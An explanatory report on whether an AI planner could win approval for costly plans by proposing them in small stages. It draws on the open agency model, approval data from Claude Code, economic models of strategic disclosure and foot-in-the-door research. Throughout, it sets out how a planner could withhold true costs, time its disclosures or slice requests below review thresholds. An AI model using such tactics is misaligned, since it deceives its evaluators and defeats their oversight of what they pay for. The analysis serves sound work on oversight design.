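# Could an AI planner win approval for costly plans by proposing them in small steps?

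## What is a staged proposal, and who approves it?

A staged proposal is a plan submitted for approval one part at a time. Builders and drug developers routinely work this way. On a building project, for example, a manager signs off a survey, then a design, then the foundations. Some designs for AI systems work similarly. A planner generates proposals, and an evaluator, which may be a person or another AI model, approves or rejects each one. An executor then carries out the approved ones.

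Designers separate proposing from approving so that a capable AI system can suggest actions without being free to take them. But a planner that is rewarded for approvals might learn to submit small, agreeable first steps that later make a costly continuation look necessary. The evaluator would approve each step of a plan it would have rejected as a whole at the start. Psychologists have studied related tactics in people since at least the 1970s. There is little direct evidence that an AI planner has learned this tactic, so much of the argument is inference.

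### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls his version of the design the open agency model. He contrasts it with the usual picture of advanced AI, a single agent that holds its own goals, forms its plans internally (perhaps in secret) and acts on them. An open agency divides these functions among people and separate AI systems. People give the goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return competing plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the rest. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in incremental actions, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors watch the results and feed them into revisions of the plan. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* says explicitly that humans choose among the plans, while AI systems compete to point out problems to them.

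Drexler notes that one large AI model could fill any or all of the roles in this framework. He recommends the framework for work such as building a factory or developing a drug. In such work, later steps depend on earlier ones, so some staging is unavoidable.

The researcher davidad gave a similar name to a different proposal in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It also separates planning from acting, but its safety comes from an algorithm that mathematically checks a policy against a formal model of the world before deployment. Because this check covers whole courses of events, it should leave less room for a plan that looks harmless only in pieces. In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the British research programme that grew out of this proposal had moved £18 million into its work on formal verification tools because frontier AI had advanced faster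 than expected. The programme had also turned its focus to making society more resilient, because prompt international agreement on a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI had become less likely. What follows concerns Drexler's looser design, in which evaluators read proposals and use their judgment.

Simple versions of staged proposals are already in use. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a system for building software with three AI components. The first expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. For example, it turned a request for a retro game maker into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, a second component, the generator, proposed what it would build and how to test it, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The generator was both planner and executor in this report's terms, since it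 proposed each step and carried it out. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the result. The staging had little to do with safety. The engineer had split the job into rounds because older models lost track of long tasks, and dropped the rounds when a better model arrived.

### Two approval cycles

Suppose a firm wants to replace an aging customer database, and a manager acts as evaluator. One planner proposes patching the old system, another proposes buying a complete replacement, and a third proposes only a first step, converting the customer records to a modern format for $40,000. The critics complain that the patch will last two years at most and that the replacement is expensive, but they find little wrong with the conversion. The manager approves it, the executor converts the records, and the monitors report that the work came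 in on budget.

In the second cycle, the third planner reports that the firm's billing software can't read the new format and proposes rewriting it for $90,000. A rival planner still favors patching the old system, but its proposal must now include $30,000 to convert the records back.

Four things have carried over from the first cycle, and they don't all deserve the same weight.

- The work already done. The records are in a new format, and this changes the real price of every option. The $30,000 is an exit cost, meaning what the firm loses by stopping the plan at this stage, and a sensible manager should count it.
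- The money spent. The $40,000 is gone whichever option the manager picks, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.
- The manager's own earlier yes. It alters no price at all, though going back on it may be embarrassing.
- Memory, in the form of notes and files. A planner can use a record of past approvals to fit its next proposal to the manager's taste. The manager can use the same record to add up the bill.

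An AI model with no memory of its own can still continue a project from one round to the next. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes systems in which the model starts each round afresh and reads the project's state from disk.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists repeated decisions with observable actions among the conditions that help AI components collude against the people they work for. But he argues that practical systems tend to apply fixed models to a series of problems, which amounts to "history-blind, single-move decisions". That description is fair when the problems are unrelated, but it seems much less fair when they are successive stages of one project, because the half-converted database preserves the results of earlier stages whether or not any model remembers them. Staging also doesn't need collusion, since the critics and rival planners in the example can all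 be doing their jobs. They might have caught the billing problem in the first cycle, which is a good reason to have them, but by the second cycle they all have to start from the converted records.

Drexler's more recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, relies on bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets. These bounds limit the cost of each task, but someone still has to set a limit on their total cost.

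### Who says yes today

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these single-step requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

The figures suggest that people look harder at a plan than at a single step, but the figures don't show that people approve in small steps the same plans they refuse as a whole. Most of the single requests were probably for safe, routine commands that deserved approval, and nobody compared the same plan in both forms.

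A controlled test in the same article comes closer to measuring attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it had replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% caught it. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The planted command was also unrelated to anything they had approved before, so the decline is evidence of habit or fatigue. The test doesn't show whether an earlier approval commits people to a later one.

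Since August 2026 the default evaluator in new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans has been an automated classifier. It caught 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the system returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because only blocks count toward these limits, a long run of small permitted actions would not trigger that return.

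Replacing the person with software therefore removes only part of the problem. Software doesn't get tired of clicking, and it may reverse its earlier approvals without reluctance, though whether AI evaluators defend those approvals is an empirical question. It would still face the same exit cost as the manager in the database example.

### Five related terms

Several older ideas describe parts of this pattern, and it helps to keep them apart.

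The foot-in-the-door technique means making a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. For example, a neighbor might borrow a ladder on Monday, then ask on Saturday for a day's help with painting.

Low-balling someone means getting them to agree to one price and then raising it. In the standard example, which Burger and Caputo (2015) repeat, a car salesperson agrees on a price with a customer and then "discovers" that the car has to cost $500 more.

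Salami slicing means dividing a large change into parts that are each too small to provoke refusal or review. The strategist Thomas Schelling, in a passage that Athenarium reproduces, describes a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet, stands up, wades a little, and before long is nearly swimming out of sight.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and can't recover. The price of a non-refundable concert ticket is sunk by the evening of the concert, whether or not its owner goes.

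Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of earlier investments or decisions. For example, a driver might pay for a fourth repair on a car that keeps breaking down so as not to "waste" the first three.

Isenberg and Brauer (2022) class foot-in-the-door and the low-ball together, as strategies in which a small preparatory act makes people more likely to accept a demanding request afterwards. In foot-in-the-door, the first yes is followed by a new, bigger request, while in the low-ball the request stays the same but its terms get worse. To the extent that they work, both rely on the effect of the person's earlier agreement, which psychologists have tested in many experiments. Salami slicing can work without that effect. It needs only an evaluator, such as a parent or a machine, that judges each slice separately and approves those below some threshold.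 Sunk cost is what has already been spent, and escalation is one way people respond to it.

The database plan could be nearly any of these, depending on the details. If the planner had quoted $40,000 as the price of the entire replacement, the $90,000 request would be a low-ball. If each item had cost just under the amount that requires a director's signature, the plan would be salami slicing.

The salami comparison comes from politics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without setting off a major war, traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of cutting his rivals off "like slices of salami". In that study, every slice is a fait accompli, a change that one state makes without its rival's consent, whereas a planner gets consent for each step. In both cases, though, the side that objects must act to undo what has already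 been done. The rival must start a damaging confrontation to restore the old situation, and an evaluator who wants to stop a half-finished plan must propose scrapping completed work.

### Honest and exploitative staging

Small steps are standard safety advice because they limit the damage that one bad decision can do and give people a chance to learn something before the next. Drexler counts incremental action among the features that make failures less catastrophic when AI components are imperfectly aligned with human wishes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* grants that asking before each action "keeps users safe", though it criticizes the practice for causing fatigue. The main difficulty is that a planner could exploit the same procedure, since a small step is easy to approve and, once it is finished, the evaluator faces a different choice from the one at the start.

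Honest staging means splitting a plan so that early steps yield information and stopping stays cheap. For example, a farmer might drill one test well to check for water before ordering pumps. If the well is dry, the farmer has lost only the cost of drilling it. The firm with the database could have copied a few hundred records into the new format, left the originals alone, and run the billing software on the copies. That would have exposed the problem for very little money. Instead, the firm discovered it after converting all the records, when turning back cost $30,000.

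The two first steps look alike on paper. Both are modest and have a budget, so a critic who asks only whether the step itself is sensible will accept either one. Many real steps fall between the two. By laying a foundation, for example, a builder learns about the soil but also commits the owner to the site, and there may be no cheaper way to learn this.

The second kind of staging counts as exploitative even if the planner neither wants the costly outcome nor has represented it anywhere. *Salami Tactics* makes the same allowance for governments, whose leaders may have no campaign planned in advance and may simply take the next opening when the last one has worked. With AI, the approval process itself can shape the proposals. The engineer who built Anthropic's three-part system found that a phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria pushed the generator's web designs toward one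 particular look, which nobody had asked for. An effect of prompts on web designs is far from a planner learning to stage a budget, but training on approvals could plausibly have a similar unintended effect. If plans that open with a cheap conversion win approval more often than plans that state the full cost, a training process that rewards approval will produce more plans that open that way.

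## How can a series of sensible approvals add up to a plan nobody would have approved?

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a simpler plan than the database project, which had several prices changing at once. The simpler plan is worth 100 to the evaluator if the executor finishes it and nothing otherwise. The planner states a cost of 90, including 60 for the first stage, but the true cost is 150. An evaluator who knew this at the start would refuse, because the plan loses 50.

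She could end up paying for it anyway in at least three ways. Once the first stage is complete, finishing may really be her best option. She may give some weight to the money she has already spent. Or she may never look at the whole plan, because each request is too small to trigger a review. What follows uses arithmetic and economic theory to show what can happen under stated assumptions. It doesn't estimate how often people or AI systems behave this way.

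### Finishing a bad plan can be rational

The evaluator approves the first stage and pays 60. She then learns that the rest will cost 90, when she expected 30. If she stops now, she loses 60. If she finishes, she pays 150 in all for something worth 100, and loses 50. Finishing is better by 10, and she can reach that conclusion without any bias, by comparing the remaining cost of 90 with the finished plan's value of 100.

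She is trapped because the first stage is so large. A plan that costs 150 and yields 100 becomes worth finishing once she has spent 50. If the first stage had cost 40, finishing would have cost another 110, and she would have stopped with a loss of 40.

An observer could easily mistake this reasoning for the sunk cost fallacy, because heavy past spending and a small remaining bill tend to go together. An online essay, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, describes a dispute in biology that involved the same confusion. Robert Trivers argued that parents favor an older offspring because they have invested more in it. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that parents favor it because it needs less further investment. Maestripieri and Alleva later separated the two explanations by testing how fiercely mother mice defended their litters against an intruder. Mothers who had raised eight pups until researchers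 removed four a few hours before the test fought no harder than mothers who had raised only four all along. Mothers who still had eight fought harder than either group.

The result also depends on the plan being worthless until it is finished. If the evaluator could sell the half-finished work for 25, she would lose 35 by stopping and 50 by finishing, so she would stop. An exit cost has the opposite effect. If she had to pay 30 to restore the old arrangement after stopping, as in the database example, she would rationally finish for any remaining cost below 130.

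### Wouldn't she see it coming?

A rational evaluator knows that costs sometimes overrun, so one could object that she would foresee the trap and refuse the first stage.

She would, if bad plans were common enough. But suppose that 90% of the plans that look like this one cost 90 and the other 10% cost 150. The expected cost is 96, so she expects to gain 4 and approves. When a plan turns out to be one of the costly ones, she still finishes it, for the reason above. Over 100 such plans, she gains 10 on each of 90 and loses 50 on each of the other ten, which leaves her 400 ahead. She hasn't made a mistake at any point, but if the planner had disclosed the true costs at the outset, she would have refused the ten costly plans and been 900 ahead.

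The objection does set a limit, though. If a share *q* of the plans is bad, her expected gain is 10 − 60*q*, which reaches zero when one plan in six is bad. Above that share she refuses every plan, including the good ones. So a rational evaluator who has the odds right doesn't lose money on average, though she misses gains that disclosure would have given her. But if she believes that 10% of plans are bad when the true share is 30%, she approves them and loses an average of 8 per plan. Such a mistake seems a realistic danger with a new AI planner that has a short record, or with one whose proposals change as its training continues.

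The same limit applies again after a surprise. The remaining 90 is only an estimate from the planner whose last estimate was wrong. If the rest might really cost 150, the evaluator must again decide whether to pay 90 for something worth 100 at some risk of paying 150. Continuing makes sense as long as she puts that risk below one in six, and after one overrun she may well put it higher. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues that past spending is evidence about what remains. It may mean that the project is nearly finished or that the job is harder than anyone thought, so an evaluator who ignores it completely loses useful information.

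### Moving the goalposts

So far the planner has withheld one number and done nothing else. The economics paper *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) works out the best an informed party can do by choosing what to reveal and when.

Their model has a manager and a worker. The worker doesn't know how difficult the task is, meaning how long it will take. The worker dislikes effort, is rewarded only on finishing, and can quit at any time. The manager knows how long the task will take, wants the worker to continue for as long as possible, and can influence the worker only through information. Economists call the manager the "principal" and the worker the "agent", which can confuse readers used to calling an AI system the agent. Here, the manager corresponds to the planner, and the worker, who bears the burden and can stop, corresponds to the evaluator.

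Suppose the worker is too pessimistic about the task's difficulty to begin. The manager's best policy is to start by partially disclosing how difficult it is, which makes the worker optimistic enough to begin. If the task is difficult, the worker learns this only after he has done enough work to be close to finishing. He then completes a task that he would have refused at the outset.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) gives a numerical example. An easy task takes 1 unit of time and a difficult one takes 2, and 80% of tasks are difficult. A worker won't start a task he knows is difficult, but he will finish it if he has already put in 0.75 units. Out of 100 tasks, the manager identifies 70 difficult ones at the start, and the worker drops them. The remaining 20 easy and 10 difficult tasks take 4/3 units on average, which is just short enough for the worker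 to start them. At time 0.75 the manager reveals which ten are difficult, and the worker finishes those too.

The same policy works on the plan worth 100. Suppose that half of all plans cost 150. The evaluator would expect to lose an average of 20 per plan, so without disclosure she would refuse them all. If the planner disclosed every bad plan, it would win 50 approvals out of 100, and the evaluator would gain 500. If it disclosed only 40 of the 50 bad plans, it would win 60 approvals. The evaluator would gain 500 on the good plans and lose 500 on the ten remaining bad ones, so she would break even and be just willing to approve them. (Disclosing one more would leave her slightly ahead.) More generally, Koh and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that when the informed side always prefers delay, its best policy leaves the other side no better off than if it had never started.

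*Contracting over persistent information* (2020) explains that Ely and Szydlowski's manager makes the opening disclosure only when the promise of full information later is too weak to get the worker started. The planner could stay silent at the start if 10% of plans were bad, but it would have to give up some of the bad plans if 50% were. The paper also notes that the manager discloses more often when there are more than two levels of difficulty. A project with many possible costs could therefore produce a series of upward revisions, each too late to stop the work.

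### What the result assumes

Ely and Szydlowski's manager withholds information but never lies, and the worker understands the disclosure policy from the start. A planner that had the figure 150 and gave the cost as 90 would be lying, but it wouldn't need to lie. In the 10% case, it could truthfully say that plans of this kind usually cost 90.

The original policy also requires the manager to keep a promise to disclose at time 0.75. By then the worker is far enough along that the manager would rather stay silent a little longer, and a worker who expected this might not begin. Koh and colleagues solve this problem with what they call "inching" the goalposts, in contrast to "teleporting" them. After the opening disclosure, the manager tells some workers, at random moments, that their task is easy. Workers who hear nothing slowly grow more pessimistic, but at each moment the prospect of good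 news is just enough to keep them going. The total effort is the same as under the original policy, and the manager never has to commit to more than the next moment's disclosure.

The commitment assumption may be less demanding for AI planners than it looks. A model whose weights don't change will tend to report in the same way from one project to the next, and evaluators can learn the pattern. That regularity could have the same effect as a promise. This is a conjecture about how the theory applies to AI, and the economists' papers don't address it.

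Delay doesn't always help the informed side. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) studies a similar relationship in which the worker is unsure of the reward instead of the difficulty. In that setting, spreading information over time is valuable only if the manager is less patient than the worker and the worker becomes pessimistic when no news arrives. So the case for moving the goalposts depends on both what the evaluator is uncertain about and what the planner gains from delay.

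### When the planner doesn't know the cost either

Often nobody knows at the start what a project will cost, so the planner has no true figure to withhold, and the evaluator's loss may just be bad luck. But the planner can still gain by controlling later reports.

*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup and its investor. The project has two stages, such as building a prototype and then a product, and each takes an unpredictable amount of time. The investor pays continuously, can stop for good at any moment, and earns a profit only if both stages are complete before an outside deadline. The startup benefits from the funding itself, so it wants the investor to keep paying. At the start neither side knows more than the other, but only the startup will see the progress, and it proposes the terms on which it will report.

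The startup's best terms depend on how attractive the project looks. If the investor would fund it to the end regardless, the startup reports nothing. If the project looks good, but not good enough for that, the startup promises only to report completion, and delays that report so that the funding lasts longer. If the project looks doubtful, the startup promises to report bad news as well. It then reports completion at once and sets an interim date at which it will admit if the first stage is unfinished.

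An investor who is keen at the start therefore hears the least about missed milestones. The same could happen to an evaluator who likes a planner's first proposal. But Senkov assumes that the investor has no outside monitor, because experts are too scarce or the startup keeps them out. Drexler's open agency includes separate monitors, and if they can see the progress themselves, the planner loses most of its control over what the evaluator hears.

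### What a record of losses can show

A rational evaluator may finish bad plans, so a single plan finished at a loss is weak evidence that she judged badly. A long record of such losses can be stronger evidence. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask which sequences of decisions could be rational given some flow of information that an outside observer can't see.

One of their cases is a two-round version of Ely and Szydlowski's model. Each round of effort costs *c*, and the reward *R* is between *c* and 2*c*. An easy task needs one round and a hard task needs both. At most (*R* − *c*)/*c* of rational workers can end up putting in both rounds, which is the profit on an easy task divided by the extra cost of a hard one. For the plan worth 100, the profit is 10 and the extra cost is 60, which gives one in six again. So if an evaluator finishes a quarter of her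 plans at a loss of 50, either her beliefs about the odds were wrong or she isn't deciding rationally.

That test works only if the surprises are independent. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that if everyone sees the same good news followed by the same bad news, the whole population can rationally make the same regrettable sequence of choices. This matters for AI planners because one model may write proposals for many evaluators at once and could easily miss the same cost in all of them.

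Abandoned projects are no clearer as evidence. In another of their examples, a chief executive invests in the first round of a project and pulls out before the second. Whatever the state of the market, this is worse than never investing. She may still have acted sensibly both times if early news was good and later news was bad. With the payoffs in this example, up to two-thirds of rational firms could invest and then pull out.

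### The hold-up problem

A related danger is what economists call a hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party then demands better terms. Suppose the plan really does cost 90. The evaluator pays 60 for the first stage, and only this planner's design can use the result. Finishing should cost 30, but she would rationally pay anything below 100, so the planner can ask for 99. If a rival could finish the work for 55, the planner could ask for no more than that.

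In a hold-up, the price rises because the evaluator's alternatives have become worse, even if nobody hid a cost. An evaluator who expects this may refuse the first stage of a good plan. An AI planner doesn't keep the extra money, so the comparison holds only if something else rewards it for a larger budget or a wider scope.

### Adding a weight on sunk cost

Now suppose the evaluator counts part of her past spending as a reason to continue. There is evidence that many people do this, though it is hard to know how much weight a particular person puts on past spending. With an illustrative weight of 0.3, she continues as long as the remaining cost is below 100 plus 0.3 times what she has spent. After she spends 60 on the first stage, that limit is 118.

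In the original example the weight changes nothing, because 90 remains and she would finish anyway. If the true cost is instead 170, 110 remains after the first stage. An unbiased evaluator then stops and loses 60, while the biased one continues and loses 70. The bias also lets a planner trap her sooner. If the true cost is 150, she will continue after a first stage of about 39, whereas an unbiased evaluator would have to spend 50 first.

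Her limit rises as she spends more. Once she has spent 150, she will accept a further cost of up to 145, while an unbiased evaluator would still refuse anything over 100. If the costs keep growing, each payment makes her willing to accept a larger one.

But withholding the figure can do more damage than the bias. Suppose again that 90% of plans cost 90 and the rest cost 170. With full disclosure, the evaluator gains an average of 9 per plan. Without it, an unbiased evaluator stops the bad plans after the first stage and gains 3, while a biased one finishes them and gains 2. Withholding the figure therefore loses her 6, and the bias loses her 1 more. Other numbers would give other proportions, but here removing her bias would recover only 1 of the 7 she loses.

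Paying 110 to finish the plan doesn't by itself show that she is biased, because an unbiased evaluator with an exit cost of 18 would also have a limit of 118.

### Twelve steps of nine

Slicing a plan into small steps can get it approved without any surprise or bias. Suppose the evaluator reviews any request for 10 or more and lets smaller ones through. The planner submits twelve steps of 9, and all of them pass. Together they cost 108, which is 8 more than the finished plan is worth. The original plan, which truly costs 150, would take seventeen steps, sixteen of 9 and one of 6.

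Such a threshold is sensible. If each review takes time worth 2 to the evaluator, reviewing all twelve steps would take 24, three times the 8 she stands to lose. A single review of the whole plan would take only 2 and prevent that loss, but no single request prompts one. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. With a limit of 5, the planner could reach the same total of 108 in 27 steps of 4.

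The threshold fails to protect her when the small requests belong to one plan, but it is probably all the protection she needs if they are unrelated and the bad ones are rare.

Small steps can also bring the evaluator to a point where finishing the plan is the rational choice. If the plan costs 108, one unreviewed step of 9 leaves 99 to spend, and an evaluator who then examined the whole plan with full information would be right to finish it. If the plan costs 150, six unreviewed steps bring her to 54 spent and 96 remaining. From the seventh step on, the planner could disclose everything and still win approval, so it needs the small steps only until then.

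### What each route requires

The table uses the plan that is worth 100 and costs 150, with the sunk cost weight of 0.3 and the review threshold of 10.

| Route | What the planner withholds | Order of the work | Size of the steps | What the evaluator is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational continuation | The true cost, until she has spent 50 | The costly discovery comes late and the value comes at the end | A first stage of at least 50 | Unbiased, and believes that fewer than one plan in six is bad |
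| Weight on sunk cost | The true cost, until she has spent about 39 | The same | A first stage of at least 39 | Gives past spending a weight of 0.3 |
| Slicing | Nothing about any single step, though the total never comes up | Almost any order | Every step below 10 | Reviews only large requests and keeps no running total |

Order matters most in the first two rows. If a small test at the start could reveal whether a plan will cost 90 or 150, the evaluator would refuse the bad plans before paying for the first stage. When 10% of plans are bad, the test would raise her gain per plan from 4 to as much as 9. A planner could remove this benefit by scheduling the test last, without changing the budget.

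The evaluator's own history matters only in the second row. Someone who took over after the first stage would have no past spending to defend. She would stop the plan with 110 still to pay but, like her predecessor, would finish the one with 90 to pay. In the slicing case, she would approve the same steps as her predecessor if she used the same threshold.

Of the three routes, slicing requires the least foresight. For the other two, the planner needs to know roughly when the true cost will become known and how much the evaluator will have spent by then. A planner could learn to slice without forecasting costs at all, if the evaluator kept approving requests for 9 and questioning requests for 11.

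## Does agreeing to a small request make people agree to a larger one?

In the last section's arithmetic, the evaluator's earlier approvals mattered only through the money she had spent and the work that remained. But agreeing to a small request may make people more likely to agree to a larger one even when they have spent nothing. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly by asking strangers for favors. They usually find the effect, but it is smaller than the famous early experiments suggest, and under some conditions it disappears or reverses. All of the evidence below comes from people, so applying it to AI planners is inference.

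### Soap and billboards

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes both in detail. In the first, a caller asked housewives whether several men from a consumer organization could come into their homes and list all their household products. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered some questions by phone a few days earlier about the soap they used.

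Those women had done a small favor, but they had also become familiar with the organization. Freedman and Fraser therefore added two more groups. In one, the caller only told the women that the organization existed. In the other, the women agreed to answer questions, but the caller postponed the interview. Neither group accepted the visit significantly more often than women who had received no earlier call.

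In the second experiment, the large request was for homeowners to allow a big safe-driving billboard in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked some of the homeowners to display a small sign or sign a petition, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. The second requester acted as though the two visits were unrelated.

| Large request | What came first | People | Agreed |
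|---|---|---|---|
| Home visit | Nothing | 36 | 22% |
| Home visit | Hearing about the organization | 36 | 28% |
| Home visit | Agreeing to questions that never came | 36 | 33% |
| Home visit | Answering questions about soap | 36 | 53% |
| Billboard | Nothing | 24 | 17% |
| Billboard | Petition, California's beauty | 19 | 47% |
| Billboard | Small sign, California's beauty | 21 | 48% |
| Billboard | Petition, safe driving | 23 | 48% |
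| Billboard | Small sign, safe driving | 25 | 76% |

Homeowners who had signed a stranger's petition about California's beauty were almost three times as likely to agree to a different stranger's request to put up a road safety billboard as homeowners who hadn't been asked to sign. Because the second request came from someone else, feeling indebted to the requester can't explain the difference. However, the groups were so small that one person's answer changed a group's acceptance rate by four or five percentage points.

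The women who agreed to answer questions but were never asked them are the closest match to an evaluator, who approves a plan and leaves an executor to carry it out. Their rate of agreeing to the larger request was 11 percentage points higher than that of women who got no earlier call. With 36 women in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size or hide a real effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval alone makes people more likely to agree to a larger request.

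Agreeing to a first request can make people more likely to agree to a second even if they fail at the first. In an experiment by Dolinski, a man stopped pedestrians and asked the way to a street that didn't exist. About 100 metres further on, a woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of the people who had tried to give directions, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people the man hadn't stopped.

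### The later record

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984), a meta-analysis, pooled many experiments to estimate the average foot-in-the-door effect. It found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, which it described as small. If about half of all people agree, that is a gap of about 17 percentage points between those who got a small request first and those who didn't. The correlation is roughly 0.32 for the soap questions and 0.59 for the safe-driving sign.

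A more recent estimate is somewhat higher. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 effects from foot-in-the-door experiments in which both requests were for some kind of help. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. If a third of people would agree to a large request on its own, an effect of that size means about half would agree to it after a smaller one.

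That figure may be too high. The samples were small, with a median of 74 people, and unsuccessful experiments from the 1970s and 1980s are hard to trace. One statistical check for missing studies found no sign of them. A second check did find signs, but correcting for them slightly raised the estimate, so the checks don't settle whether the figure is too high. Ferguson and colleagues also left out every experiment in which the second request came in a later session, because something between the sessions might have influenced the answer. This rule excludes the experiments that started the field, in which Freedman and Fraser waited days or weeks before making the second request.

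In experiments outside the foot-in-the-door literature, people who had done, recalled or imagined one good deed were on average no more likely to do another. The foot-in-the-door effect therefore seems to depend on something about requests for help, perhaps that the second request is larger than the first.

Repeating the original experiment has given mixed results. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, making the small request first worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country. The article also notes that nobody has reproduced an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports a closer replication of the reverse tactic, which is to open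 with an enormous request and retreat to a smaller one. When tested on 410 people in Cologne, that tactic worked almost exactly as it had 45 years earlier.

Ferguson and colleagues found no trend with publication year in their 37 effects, which is evidence against the idea that people have learned to resist the foot-in-the-door technique. This finding and the replication results can both be right, because the experiments behind the 37 effects took place within one session, while the replications followed a design with a long gap between requests.

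Dillard and colleagues concluded that the technique works only for prosocial requests, which help other people or a cause. In a field experiment by Reingen and Kernan (1979), making a small request first had no significant effect on whether people agreed to a commercial request for information. Most plans that an AI system would submit to a firm are more like commercial requests than prosocial ones.

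### What the first yes might do

The best-known explanation is self-perception. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes from their behavior, as an onlooker would. A woman unsure whether she likes soap operas may decide that she does because she watches them every day. Similarly, someone who has answered a stranger's questions without pay or pressure may conclude that she is a helpful person, and then act like one.

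If that is right, paying for the first favor should spoil the effect, because the money explains why people agreed. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir tested this in a 1979 experiment that Dolinski recounts. They phoned people to ask for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, and offered half of them $1.50 for it. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. In the unpaid group, 64% agreed, compared with 45% of people who had received no earlier call and 33% of the paid group.

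Children provide another test, because earlier research had suggested that those under seven can't yet draw conclusions about themselves from their own behavior. Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) gave children coupons for toys and asked them to give one back for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play or sort colored paper for children in hospital. Giving back a coupon had no effect on what five- and six-year-olds chose. It had a clear effect on ten- and eleven-year-olds, and a borderline one on the group in between.

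*Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) reports an experiment in which some undergraduates signed a letter to the president about aid for the homeless and, a few days later, got a call about a food drive. Among students with a clear and settled idea of who they were, signing the letter made them more likely to agree to the second request.

More direct tests have given the theory less support. Between the first request and the second, Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured how altruistic people thought they were. The first favor led some people to see themselves as more altruistic and made some likelier to grant the second request, but these weren't the same people. Two of the theory's predictions also failed across the studies that Ferguson and colleagues pooled. The effect didn't depend on whether the first act was real or imagined, or on whether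 the two acts were of the same kind, after adjusting for other differences. That test was crude, since most of the studies weren't foot-in-the-door experiments.

Timing is also a problem for the idea that agreeing to a request changes how people see themselves. Dolinski (2009) showed in two simple studies that people get several requests on an ordinary day, and grant some and refuse others. If each answer changed their view of themselves, that view would keep changing all day, and it's hard to see why signing a petition two weeks ago should matter more than every answer since. In his later book, he suggests that people draw a conclusion about themselves only when the second request makes them stop and think, and they remember having agreed to something similar. If he is right, a planner might be more likely to win approval if it opened its proposal by listing what the evaluator had already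 approved than if it left her to remember, though nobody seems to have tested this on evaluators.

Another explanation is that people want to be consistent, whatever they think of themselves. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much participants valued consistency, then asked some of them three quick questions about television before asking everyone to answer a 50-item questionnaire. Among people who valued consistency highly, the quick questions raised agreement from 50% to 66%. Among the rest, agreement was 71% without the quick questions and 68% with them. The small request therefore only brought those who valued consistency highly up to roughly the level of everyone else. Their groups had about 50 people each, so the rise is suggestive but not firm.

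Some of the effect may come from people learning from the first request. Rittle (1981) arranged for people to meet a child struggling with a vending machine, and most of them helped. Afterwards they were less inclined than other participants to think that helping a stranger leads to trouble, though they didn't rate themselves as significantly more altruistic. Similarly, an evaluator who approves a first step and sees it come in on budget has some evidence that approving doesn't lead to trouble. That inference may be reasonable, unless the planner chose an easy first step to encourage it.

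Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses and concluded that at least six processes can play a part, some of which push people toward refusal. He argues that together they explain why the technique sometimes works, sometimes fails and sometimes backfires. This is probably true, but an explanation with so many processes can fit almost any result, and it gives little guidance about a new setting such as the review of plans. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, discusses evidence that "foot-in-the-door" covers two separate strategies with different mechanisms, which might be why the tests disagree.

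### When people push back

Reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing, is one of the processes that work against the requester. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a large request of people who had already agreed to a small one, either at once or two days later, and through either the same person or someone new. Three of the four combinations raised agreement above that of a control group who heard only the large request. When the same person asked again at once, agreement fell below the control group's.

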